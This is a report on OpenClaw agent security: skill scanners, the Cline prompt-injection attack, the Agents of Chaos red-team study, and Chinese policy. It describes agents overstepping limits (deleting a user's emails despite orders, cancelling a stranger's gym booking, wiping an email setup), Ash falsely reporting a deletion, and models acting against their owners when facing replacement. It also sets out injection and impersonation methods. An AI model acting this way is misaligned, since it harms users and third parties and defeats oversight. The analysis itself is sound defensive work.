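The scanners raised many false alarms and missed much of what worried the reviewers, who found a concern in about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These rates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March. Skills that had not changed since then may differ from the rest of ClawHub. A scanner built to find malware should not be expected to flag every privacy concern.

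Outsiders later had less material for such checks. Xiong and Zhang report that the public archive of ClawHub's skill files went offline during their study and that the site stopped showing users' comments.

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, tested whether skills flagged as dangerous still looked suspicious when considered alongside the software projects they belonged to. A deletion command, for example, may look dangerous by itself but make sense in a tool for cleaning up servers. They sampled 2,887 pairs of a skill and its GitHub project, using skills that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had rated as high risk. A language model then compared each skill with its project's documentation and code. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

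This result is good evidence that scanners exaggerate the danger when they examine skills in isolation. Two researchers also inspected 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all of them harmless. But the 0.52% figure does not cover ClawHub's skills, which the researchers excluded because ClawHub stores them itself, without a surrounding GitHub project to examine. In their March data, 44.1% of ClawHub skills contained scripts, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere, so there is little reason to assume the result would be the same for ClawHub.

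The test could also miss attacks. To save money, the researchers gave the model at most three files from each project and 100 lines from each file. Koi had found a backdoor around line 180 of an otherwise working prediction-market tool, and a similar backdoor could have fallen outside those limits. The 15 suspicious skills matched their projects, but the projects themselves looked suspicious. A malicious skill in an innocent project could have ended up among the 121 skills that their projects only weakly supported. Even if all 121 were malicious, fewer than 5% of the flags would be confirmed.

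ClawHub stores its own copies of skills, which protects it from an attack that can affect two other skill directories. Those directories send users to projects on GitHub, where an attacker can sometimes register an abandoned account name and replace the contents. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed in this way and reserved the account names themselves to prevent such attacks.

### How an issue title led to an unwanted OpenClaw

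The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw behind the Cline attack and published his correspondence with the company in *Clinejection*. On 21 December 2025, Cline began using Anthropic's Claude to sort the bug reports, or issues, on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and Cline's software inserted its title into the instructions for Claude, which could run commands.

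In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, Claude installed a certain package every time he put an instruction to do so in a title. He reported the flaw on 1 January and tried to reach Cline several more times over the next five weeks, but nobody at the company addressed it.

On 28 January someone else filed issue 8904. According to grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, the issue's title looked like a performance report but contained an instruction for Claude to install a package from a lookalike address. Claude did so, and the package ran a script that put more than 10 gigabytes of junk into a store of files shared by Cline's automated jobs. This made GitHub delete the legitimate files, which the script replaced with altered ones. When Cline's nightly release job loaded the altered files, the attacker could steal the tokens that let the job publish new versions.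 Khan found failures consistent with such an attack in the release records from 31 January to 3 February.

Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the issue-sorting system the same day. The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working Cline tokens, and Khan told Cline. Cline mistakenly replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token. It later told Khan that it had deleted the wrong token on 9 February and left the stolen one active. Grith writes that Cline discovered this mistake on 11 February, but Cline's letters to Khan show that it still believed the tokens were safe that day.

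At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public registry of software packages. This version included an added instruction that automatically installed the latest OpenClaw, according to Cline's security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token.

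*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) addresses whether Khan's disclosure caused the attack. The dates suggest it did not, since the planted issue and the suspicious failures both came before his post. However, Grith reports that the attacker had found a demonstration in Khan's test project. Cline still had more than five weeks to fix the flaw before Khan went public, and another eight days to revoke the token.

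### What the copies did

The monitoring company StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads of the altered version. Grith reported these in its headline as 4,000 machines, but one machine can download a package more than once, and some downloads come from automated systems. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. This confirms that copies reached real computers, but it doesn't show how many.

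There is no evidence that the copies did anything after installation. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) describes OpenClaw as a legitimate project and states that "No malicious code was delivered". Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), rated the impact low because the update neither installed the gateway as a background service nor started it. OpenClaw cannot read mail or run commands unless it is running. Users still had an agent they had not asked for on their machines, and the attacker could have used the same token to distribute malware.

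Zheng and colleagues describe an attack in early 2026 on Axios, a widely used software component. The attacker stole the npm credentials of the Axios maintainer and published a malicious version. Its installation script gave the attacker remote control of the victim's computer by downloading a program that had versions for Windows, Mac and Linux. Systems running OpenClaw were among those affected, although nobody had attacked OpenClaw itself.

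### Why Grith called Cline a confused deputy

Grith applies the idea of the confused deputy, which David C had used for language models, to Cline's customers. They had authorised Cline to act on their computers. Whoever had stolen the token used that authority, through the altered update, to install OpenClaw, a second agent that the customers had never evaluated or agreed to.

The term fits Claude's part in the attack more closely. Cline had given Claude permission to run commands to handle bug reports, and a stranger got it to misuse that permission through the title of a report. The later publication was closer to ordinary theft, because the attacker had a valid token and did not need to trick npm.

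Grith, which was preparing to sell a product that checks agents' actions, argues that software should have examined Claude's command before running it, whatever the issue title said. Cline also now requires cryptographic proof that each release came from its own release process, which makes a stolen token useless. Grith believes this alone would have prevented the attack, but the attacker had been able to run code inside the nightly release job and might still have published from there. Cline separately closed that route by no longer loading files from the shared store in jobs that handle publishing credentials.

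## The agent as co-worker and as insider threat

Cline had set up its own bug-sorting agent and knew what it was for. But an employer may not know that an employee has connected a personal OpenClaw agent to a work account, where the agent can do most of what the employee can.

### Working under an employee's name

An agent can get into a company's systems in several ways, according to ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), a digest of an October article in The Hacker News. An employee may approve a consent screen that gives the agent a token for a cloud service, save a work password in a browser the agent controls, or paste in an access key. An agent on the employee's own computer may need none of these, because it can open any file, note or email that the employee can open there.

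However the agent gets access, the company's logs record its actions under the employee's name. If the agent downloads a customer list, the log shows the employee downloading it from a familiar computer with a valid login. Security teams often catch stolen passwords by looking for logins from unfamiliar places, but that would not help here. O'Reilly's warning that stolen data could pass for normal traffic also applies to data that an agent leaks by mistake.

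Companies faced a similar problem when staff began bringing their own phones to work, but they could register those phones and block the rest. An agent that uses its owner's login has no separate identity to register. Website operators have the same difficulty, and ClawBeat reports that Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, because it did not identify itself as a bot.

OpenClaw also leaves more to its user than some commercial agents do. *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, by the security company Trend Micro, compares it with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. ChatGPT Agent needs the user's approval for sensitive tasks such as sending email, and it blocks bank transfers. OpenClaw enforces neither restriction, and users can give it any permission without a security check. Trend Micro considers the risks common to all agents, but thinks this freedom makes them worse.

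Evidence on how many employees use OpenClaw without permission is thin. Trend Micro writes that one in five organisations had deployed it without the IT department's approval, but attributes the figure to "a recent report" that it does not name. The same article advertises a product that finds unsanctioned OpenClaw installations. The figure could also reflect very few users, because an organisation counts whether one engineer or half the staff installed the program. If every organisation had 1,000 employees who each decided independently, one in five organisations would have at least one user when about one employee in 4,500 had installed OpenClaw.

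### Malicious, careless and hijacked insiders

A malicious salesperson might sell the customer list to a rival, a careless one might send it to the wrong address, and a thief might hijack a salesperson's account and copy it. An agent can cause the same losses, but it resembles a careless employee or one whose account has been hijacked more than a malicious one.

An agent with wide access can harm a company just as a careless employee would, by misreading a request or losing track of a limit. An outsider can also hijack an agent, often more easily than an employee's account, because a thief normally needs a password to get into the account, while a well-written email may be enough to take over the agent. Changing the password afterwards would not remove a false instruction the agent had saved to its memory.

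Employees who steal usually want money or revenge, so employers can look for signs of debt or resentment and threaten prosecution. In the best-documented OpenClaw incidents, the agent did harm while carrying out someone's request and showed no sign of a grudge against its owner. But language models in simulated companies sometimes took the kind of harmful action expected of a malicious insider when goals conflicted or the models faced replacement, according to a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues cited in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). A dishonest employee could also use an obedient agent to steal files faster.

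### Why "confirm before acting" failed

The deletion of Summer Yue's emails is an example of carelessness by an agent. She had used OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. In February she pointed it at her real inbox and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted hundreds of emails anyway.

In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, OpenClaw's summarising of long conversations, and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. If she is right, even a perfectly obedient model would have failed, because it no longer received that instruction. Her weeks of testing could not reveal the problem because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. She called it a "rookie mistake", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed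 OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Losing the order to wait does not fully explain why the agent started deleting. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so either the summary also lost or distorted that request, or something else led the model to act. Another user suspected that the agent's files told it to be proactive. Yue replied that she had already deleted all such instructions she could find, but did not yet know whether she had missed any.

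She also could not stop it from her phone. Her screenshots show that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. It kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". The gateway handles each session's messages one at a time, so her orders may have been waiting for the current job to finish. She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and shut down its processes. A human assistant would have deleted far fewer emails in those minutes and would probably have answered her first message.

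The agent later acknowledged that it had broken her instruction and said it had saved a firm rule to its memory that it must show the plan and get approval before acting. If the rule went into MEMORY.md, compacting the chat would not remove it, but the model could still fail to follow it.

### Going further than the user asked

Yue had set a limit, but the agent lost it. Other users had set no clear limit, and their agents did things that a human assistant would probably have checked with them first.

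*Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report published by The Star, describes a user named Luo who told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook and other platforms because he wanted to explore what it could do. The agent was soon screening potential dates for him on MoltMatch, a site where agents look for partners for their owners. This was within the wording of his request, since a dating site is a platform. AFP also found that one of the site's most popular profiles used a real person's photos without permission, though it is unclear whether an agent or a person chose them.

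In another case, an agent harmed a stranger. Andrew Bird, an Australian software developer, asked his agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, to book a popular gym class. The agent discovered that it could book beyond the gym's time limit. The excess was several weeks according to eSecurity Planet's *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member* and months according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026). Bird was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent tested whether it could cancel another member's place, and the test removed the person at the top of the list and moved Bird to third.

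The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642*, which dates the event to 30 April, records that the agent could not restore the member's place when Bird asked. The account is based on chat logs and screenshots that he gave to the Australian broadcaster ABC.

In August the security company Aikido tried to reproduce the incident. It built an imitation gym site with the same two weaknesses. Only the web page enforced the seven-day booking limit, and the software behind it did not check who owned a booking before cancelling it. Aikido then ran ten conversations with Opus 4.6 in an April version of OpenClaw. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026), the agent got round the booking limit in nine of them, and in five of those nine it did so after the user's first message. In two conversations it cancelled another (fictional) member's booking before stopping itself. After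 one of these cancellations, the model wrote that it should not have tested this on a real reservation.

The nine-in-ten figure does not apply to every request for an agent to book a class. The Hacker News notes that all ten opening messages directed the model to the software behind the website, and several mentioned the seven-day limit while asking for regular bookings. Aikido did not test a plain booking request for comparison. It also switched off the model's extended reasoning, though it thought leaving it on would probably have led to more refusals. With ten runs, the cancellation rate under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

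None of the messages asked the model to exploit a flaw. Aikido's researcher Oliver Smith suggested that a model's safeguards may react too strongly to explicit requests and too weakly to indirect ones, or that the model may stop taking ethics into account during a long series of actions. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic had reported that the model could be "overly agentic" when using a computer, taking risky steps without asking. An employer might not notice this fault for some time, because the agent gets the employee what they wanted and harms someone else, such as a customer, a supplier or a stranger at the gym.

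### Agents of Chaos

Yue and Bird gave orders to their own agents. An employee's agent also receives messages from coworkers, customers and strangers, and Shapira and colleagues studied what such people could get an agent to do.

A team set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine and able to run day and night. The agents had email accounts and access to one of two Discord servers. They could run any command on their machines, some with administrator rights. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira on Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner. For two weeks in early 2026, the team encouraged 20 AI researchers to try to break the agents. The researchers posed as owners, invented deadlines, appealed to guilt and planted instructions in documents. Most of their attacks required no technical skill beyond writing a message.

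The agents Doug and Mira listed, created and moved files for a researcher who was not their owner and gave no good reason for asking. Another researcher said he was short of time and asked Ash for a list of recent emails. Ash sent him the senders and subjects of 124 messages, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine. Jarvis managed a mailbox in which the team had planted a fictional owner's personal details. It refused a researcher's direct request for the social security number in one email, but when asked for the whole email instead, it sent the text with the social security and bank account numbers included.

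In one case, Ash did serious damage to keep a stranger's secret. A researcher emailed it a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret, and then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting mail. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset its entire email setup, asked her twice to confirm, and went ahead without consulting its owner, who had to reinstall the software. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on the mail provider's website. A company that relied on such a report might wrongly tell a customer that it had deleted their data.

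A researcher also took over Ash by adopting the Discord display name of Ash's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash detected that the permanent user ID did not match and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of that conversation and accepted the name. It then deleted its memory and identity files and gave the researcher administrative control. The model's error, trusting a name that anyone can change, had also been present in several of OpenClaw's chat adapters.

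The attack with the widest effects began when a researcher made a friendly proposal to Ash that they write a "constitution" for the Discord server together. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher, who could still edit the document, later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these, "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash sent other agents manipulative messages meant to make them shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and sent the link to another agent without being asked.

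Some of the other failures were less serious than they sound. Two agents kept up a pointless conversation for at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. A more practical concern is that Ash, when asked to monitor a file, started two background programs with no end point, reported success and left them running. In another test, ten emails with large attachments overloaded an agent's mail server.

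The agents also resisted several attacks. One refused more than 14 variations of a request to spread a hidden instruction to other agents, including versions in which the researcher encoded the instruction, put it in an image or presented it as a system command. Another refused to forge an email's sender. Jarvis, which had given away the bank account number, refused to change the number in the stored emails. Doug recognised that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests of both agents and warned Mira, which agreed to stop complying.

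In one partial success, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be their owner and saying that a thief now controlled his Discord account. Both agents rightly refused to believe the email, and they agreed with each other that they had passed the test. But they had checked the claim by asking the Discord account, and a thief would have given the same reassuring answer as the owner.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one example. They did not try to measure how often the failures happen. They did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and several people had tried to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded. Their eleven reported failures and five cases of resistance therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely an agent is to resist an attack. The results cannot be used to rank the models either, because the worst failures involved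 Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, and the researchers did not try the same attacks on Doug and Mira.

OpenClaw's developers could also object that the team used the program in a way they advise against, since their trust model assumes that everyone who can message an agent has its owner's authority. This is a reasonable defence of the software, but it does not help employers much, because people in a workplace chat have different rights and an agent there needs to tell them apart.

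An OpenClaw agent did much better in a later public challenge, in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from his agent by email. The agent ran on Opus 4.6 with written rules against revealing passwords or running commands in response to an email. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and none succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would be below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but many people probably tried similar tricks. The challenge covered only email and one secret, while the attackers who did most harm to Ash built up a conversation on Discord. The two results are compatible, since in the LivePI tests emails rarely worked on Opus 4.6 but requests in a group chat always did.

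### Using an agent to move through a network

Orca Security researchers Roi Nisimi and Saurav Hiremath forecast that intruders could use trusted agents to move through a company's network. Krebs on Security quoted their warning about instructions planted in "overlooked fields", which agents read but staff seldom do.

Suppose an intruder can edit customer support tickets but cannot open the finance department's files. If a finance manager's agent reads new tickets every morning, an instruction in a ticket's notes might lead it to attach a payroll file to its reply. The intruder would not have to log in to the finance system, whose records would show only the manager's account opening a file that the manager often opens. Nisimi and Hiremath want companies to make "limiting AI fragility" part of their defences, by which they mean making agents harder to influence.

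There seems to be no public case of an intruder doing this inside a company through an employee's OpenClaw agent. The Cline attack comes closest, because text in a bug report led an agent to run code that exposed the company's publishing tokens. But that attacker started outside the company and manipulated an automated workflow, not an employee's assistant. *Agents of Chaos* provides laboratory evidence for parts of Orca's argument, since Ash followed instructions in a document that a stranger controlled and passed the document to another agent. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because an investigator would have trouble telling such an attack from the manager's ordinary work.

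### Blame and dismissal

After a human insider does damage, an employer can usually find out who did it and punish them. With an agent, several parties may share the blame. Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault when the agent Ash wiped its email setup. The fault could lie with the researcher who asked for it, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who allowed unrestricted commands, or the company that trained the model.

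Lawyers commenting on the gym incident said that only people and legal entities such as companies can be liable, according to 凤凰网's *澳大利亚出现首例自主网络攻击事件，AI智能体越权破解健身房系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the ABC report. They considered it unresolved whether the user, the developer, the model's provider or the operator of the poorly protected website is liable. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, had already warned that responsibility becomes very hard to establish when several models work together.

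The threat of losing a job makes many employees more careful, but an agent has no salary or reputation to protect. An employer can threaten to discipline the person who installed the agent, though that person may never have seen the message that caused the harm.

An employer can stop an agent in seconds, but this may not end the problem. The tokens it used remain valid until someone revokes them, and background programs like the ones Ash started can keep running. If the agent belongs to an employee, copies of work emails may remain on a computer the company does not own. Unlike a new employee, a new agent with the same model and files will probably repeat the old one's mistakes.

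### What employers did

Some employers banned OpenClaw before they had studied it. On 26 January Jason Grad, chief executive of the technology company Massive, told his 20 employees, none of whom had installed it yet, to keep it "off all company hardware and away from work-linked accounts". Wired published the message, and Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* reproduced it. Grad described his policy as "mitigate first, investigate second", according to Attack of the Fanboy. An executive at Meta told his team they could lose their jobs if they put OpenClaw on their regular work laptops. He feared its unpredictable behaviour could cause a privacy breach in an otherwise secure environment.

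Grad's ban was broader because it covered work accounts as well as laptops. Under a rule about laptops alone, an employee could still connect a work mailbox to an agent at home. But an employer cannot easily check whether staff follow the broader rule, because the agent uses their logins.

A rule about regular work laptops still allows the use of a separate machine, which many private users also chose. This protects the files on the main computer, but not the accounts that the agent can reach over the internet. Yue's agent ran on a Mac mini and still deleted her email. Restricting what the agent can do in an account can offer more protection. Shapira and colleagues point out that an owner can let an agent read a Google calendar but not change it. If Yue's mailbox had had similar limits, her agent could have suggested deletions but not carried them out.

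Others argued that bans would fail and that companies should allow OpenClaw under controlled conditions. LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI*, a guide for heads of security, warns that employees may adopt it whether or not their security chiefs approve. O'Reilly told Krebs on Security that the economics of agents made widespread adoption inevitable "regardless of the security tradeoffs involved". Even Ben Seri of Zafran, who had expected companies to adopt it slowly, saw little chance of suppressing users' curiosity.

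Goldman reported a survey by the software company Ivanti in which 77% of 1,200 security professionals were already at least somewhat comfortable with AI systems acting without human oversight. Ivanti's chief security officer, Daniel Spicer, thought they should not be comfortable with this. The survey covered autonomous AI in general, so it does not show that these professionals would have approved OpenClaw.

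By November the argument had moved towards treating agents like administrators. *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) uses "privileged access", a term companies already apply to accounts with unusual power, such as those that can change a server's settings or read other people's files. Companies commonly limit what these accounts can do, record their use and withdraw access when a job is finished. The comparison suits OpenClaw because its early users included developers and IT workers who often had such accounts, and an agent using one can do far more damage than an agent with an ordinary employee's login.

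Treating an agent this way would mean giving it its own account, with only the permissions its work requires. TechRepublic recommended such narrow credentials after the Aikido test, along with human approval for important actions. The company could then distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's in its records, and an administrator could cut off the agent without locking the employee out. But the employee would first have to tell the company about the agent, and might have to accept one that could do less.

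## Promotion and restriction in China

Peter Steinberger told Bloomberg that people might lose their jobs for using OpenClaw at some American companies, and for not using it at many Chinese companies. The Meta executive who threatened his team's jobs over OpenClaw fits the American case. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine* quotes Steinberger's remark as a sign of how differently the two countries received the program. Steinberger was generalising about companies he did not run, but Chinese technology firms and city governments did promote OpenClaw heavily in March 2026, while central agencies were warning about it.

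### "Raising a lobster"

Chinese users call running an OpenClaw agent "raising a lobster", after the red lobster in its logo. At the free installation event that ASPI mentioned, engineers from Tencent's cloud division put OpenClaw on people's laptops outside the company's Shenzhen headquarters on a Friday afternoon in March. According to *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026), the queue included students, retirees and office workers. People also queued at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing. *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (ETO, 2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, mentions simultaneous set-up events in three cities, where the organisers also demonstrated Chinese-made computers as secure machines for agents.

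Others paid engineers 500 yuan (about $72) to install OpenClaw at their home or office. Gordon reports that the engineers also charged to remove it if customers changed their minds. One Beijing programmer's side business grew within weeks to more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders. At 500 yuan each, those orders would have brought in 3.5 million yuan.

Steinberger had said that OpenClaw was not meant for non-technical users, but people who pay to have it installed are usually non-technical. They probably can't tell whether the installer has set a strong password or left the control panel open to the internet. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a safety notice for its staff and students, warned that a dishonest installer could plant malware or steal the keys to paid AI services.

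The shopping site Tmall reported a 40% rise in computer sales in March as some users took the precaution of buying separate machines for their agents.

It is unclear how many people were using the program. In mid-March SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active installations in China and 48,900 in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. China has about four times as many people, so the United States had more than twice as many installations per person. The true Chinese total must have been higher, since internet scans miss most laptops, but the count is far below the "millions" of users in Fergus Ryan's commentary for ASPI. People who queued for the agent also may not have kept using it. Jiang Yunhui, whom ASPI quotes from MIT Technology Review, considered it a proof of concept that was unlikely to change much for the average user yet.

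### Who gained from the craze

Within weeks, Chinese companies were offering their own versions of OpenClaw, which spared users most of the installation. MiniMax's MaxClaw and ByteDance's ArkClaw run on their makers' servers, so customers only have to sign in. Moonshot AI's KimiClaw can run on Moonshot's servers or connect to a copy of OpenClaw already on the customer's computer. Zhipu's AutoClaw installs like an ordinary desktop program. Tencent's QClaw also runs on the user's computer, and users can send it instructions through WeChat, which most people in China use for messages and payments. Alibaba, Baidu and JD.com offered OpenClaw through their cloud services.

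Cloud companies earn money by renting out the servers on which agents run and by selling access to models by the token. An agent can use five to thirty times as many tokens on a task as a chatbot does in a conversation, and one that checks its owner's inbox every half hour keeps using tokens overnight. Tencent had a further reason to give away installations, because agents gave it a chance to catch up with ByteDance, whose chatbot Doubao had 315 million users while Tencent's Yuanbao had 109 million. Gordon reports that Tencent's shares rose 8.9% in a week during the craze.

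OpenClaw gave the smaller model makers MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu an escape from costly customer acquisition, according to an article summarised by ETO. A company with a chatbot has to spend heavily to attract users, whereas OpenClaw's users already need a model and choose one from a list. MiniMax lost $1.8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $79 million. Chinese models also cost a fifth to a twentieth as much as American ones, which matters to users whose agents run all day. Demand was strong enough to create a black market in fraudulently obtained tokens for people who wanted to avoid paying for foreign models.

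A company that sells tokens earns more from an agent that keeps working than from one that waits for its owner's approval. It would lose customers after a well-publicised leak, so it has some reason to want good security, but it also benefits from getting people started quickly.

City governments proposed incentives to attract new businesses. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, proposed up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) for "one-person companies", whose founder is the only shareholder and can use agents in place of staff. Wuxi proposed up to 5 million yuan for advances in robotics and industry that used OpenClaw. ASPI also lists Hefei and Suzhou among the cities with proposals, and mentions free computing credits, office space and accommodation. The national "AI+" policy calls for every sector of the economy to adopt AI, and cities compete to show their support. Neither ASPI nor Gordon reports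 how much any city paid out or mentions any security conditions for applicants.

### Six versions under test

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* compared OpenClaw with five of the Chinese versions in April. Researchers at Xidian University and the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom wrote 205 test cases, each representing a step in a computer attack. The cases fell into 13 categories, including gathering information about a machine and its network, stealing passwords, spreading to other computers, sending data out and destroying data. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the step.

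Two of the categories, reconnaissance and discovery, are mostly requests for information about the computer and its network. The last column below excludes them.

| Version | Maker | Model in the test | Published success rate | Rate without information-gathering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | Not stated | 16.02% | 7.4% |
| OpenClaw | Open-source project | GPT-5.4 mini | 19.42% | 8.6% |
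| ArkClaw | ByteDance's Volcano Engine | Not stated | 29.61% | 19.8% |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 40.78% | 30.9% |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu | GLM-4.6V | 49.51% | 41.4% |
| QClaw | Tencent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.85% | 46.3% |

The published rates are all slightly too low, apparently because the researchers divided by 206 cases instead of 205. MaxClaw and OpenClaw differ by only seven successful attacks, which could be due to chance.

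These rates do not measure the chance that something will go wrong in ordinary use, because every test case was meant as an attack, while most of what users ask for is harmless. Many of the "attacks" were also requests a computer's owner might reasonably make. An agent failed if it displayed the machine's network settings, and one of AutoClaw's failures was printing four short test messages in a row. Information-gathering made up about two-thirds of the successful attacks on OpenClaw. The test also mostly measured how agents respond to direct requests for risky actions. A stranger would first have to get such a request to the agent, for example through a planted email, and the model might be less likely to follow it.

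The ranking also mixes the effect of the program with that of the model. QClaw ran on Claude Sonnet 4 in the test, but Tencent supplies it with Kimi K2.5 and lets users switch to other Chinese models, so its customers' results might have differed.

Only OpenClaw and KimiClaw can be compared on the same model, because the researchers also tested OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5. OpenClaw's success rate rose to 24.4% with that model, still below KimiClaw's 41%. KimiClaw tried to reach other computers on the network in eight of 12 cases, against one for OpenClaw. But it disclosed credentials in only two of 14 cases, against four for OpenClaw, and never sent data out, which OpenClaw did in three of 15. For someone mainly worried about stolen passwords and files, KimiClaw may have been safer despite its higher overall rate.

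QClaw's result is harder to explain away because few owners would want an agent to hand over credentials or send data out. It complied with 12 of 14 attempts to obtain credentials and 12 of 15 attempts to send data out. Tencent runs it inside a security sandbox, and the researchers conclude that its protection is relatively effective when it runs tools, with only 17 of 84 attacks succeeding. But their results by category add up to 47 of the 84, or 56%. They report the same figure of 17 for MaxClaw, so they probably copied it by mistake. A familiar company's name was therefore a poor guide to how cautious an agent would be.

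### Warnings and internal orders

By the time these results appeared, Chinese authorities had been warning about OpenClaw for two months.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Kind of measure | Whom it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Industry ministry | Advice | Anyone running OpenClaw |
| 10 March | CNCERT, the national computer emergency team | Advice | All users |
| By 11 March | Chinese authorities | Internal orders | Some state agencies, banks and state firms |
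| By 13 March | Some universities | Internal bans | Their staff and students |
| By 13 March | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Voluntary standards work | Makers of OpenClaw-like products |
| About 17 March | Ministry of State Security | Advice | The public |
| 22 March | CNCERT and an industry association | Advice | Individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers |
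| 31 March | TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee | Draft of advice | Individuals and organisations |

The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued the first warning, about "relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research organisation Concordia AI. The warning came a month before the queue in Shenzhen.

CNCERT, which belongs to China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued a more detailed warning in March. It said an attacker could take over an entire system through a badly configured installation, according to Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026). It also warned about prompt injection, malicious plugins and agents that delete files after misunderstanding a request. *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), a summary by Thailand's computer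 emergency team, ThaiCERT, adds that CNCERT was particularly concerned about finance and energy companies.

The internal orders had more force. Authorities told some state agencies, banks and state-owned firms to restrict OpenClaw or report installations of it. The restrictions extended to personal devices on company networks and, in at least one case, to military families, according to Bloomberg reporting that ASPI summarises. Anyone who disobeyed could presumably be disciplined at work, but the orders did not apply outside these organisations.

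The restrictions did not completely ban agents in sensitive sectors. AIIA (2026), a guide by China's AI industry alliance, describes trials in finance, manufacturing and government in which organisations ran agents on their own closed networks with as few permissions as possible. Some universities prohibited OpenClaw outright, while Shanghai Jian Qiao University explained the risks.

CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, began work on standards for "Claw" products. It wanted users to be able to follow what an agent was doing and control its permissions. The AI industry alliance focused on cloud providers, collecting examples of good practice and testing their services. This was a sensible place to start, because a change by one cloud company can protect all its customers, including those who never read security warnings. But participation was voluntary, and Tencent's cloud company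 helped write the alliance's guide, so some of the companies whose services needed checking helped decide what to check.

The warnings reached many people. The Ministry of State Security called its guidance a "safe lobster farming manual", and the phrase drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. Readers forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times on WeChat. It is unknown how many people changed their settings in response.

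Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* reports that the 22 March guidance advised ordinary users to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device or in a virtual machine. James Wilson had given similar advice in the Krebs on Security article. The guidance was voluntary, and the engineers at public events were installing OpenClaw on people's everyday laptops.

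TC260's draft guidance of 31 March covered the agent from setup to removal, along with cloud services and the security of add-on software, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026). It also advised organisations on agents that employees had installed themselves, which Trivium China's *TC260 drafts OpenClaw guidelines* (2026) calls "shadow agents".

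### From the draft to the rules of November

TC260 accepted comments on the draft until 15 April and released the final guidelines on 1 July. The draft dealt with "OpenClaw-type" agents, but the final version, which is still advisory, covers intelligent agents in general. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes the guidelines' purpose as helping people and organisations to assess, run and retire agents securely in line with existing law. At the end of July TC260 opened a consultation on another set of guidelines, which covers the security of interactions between agents.

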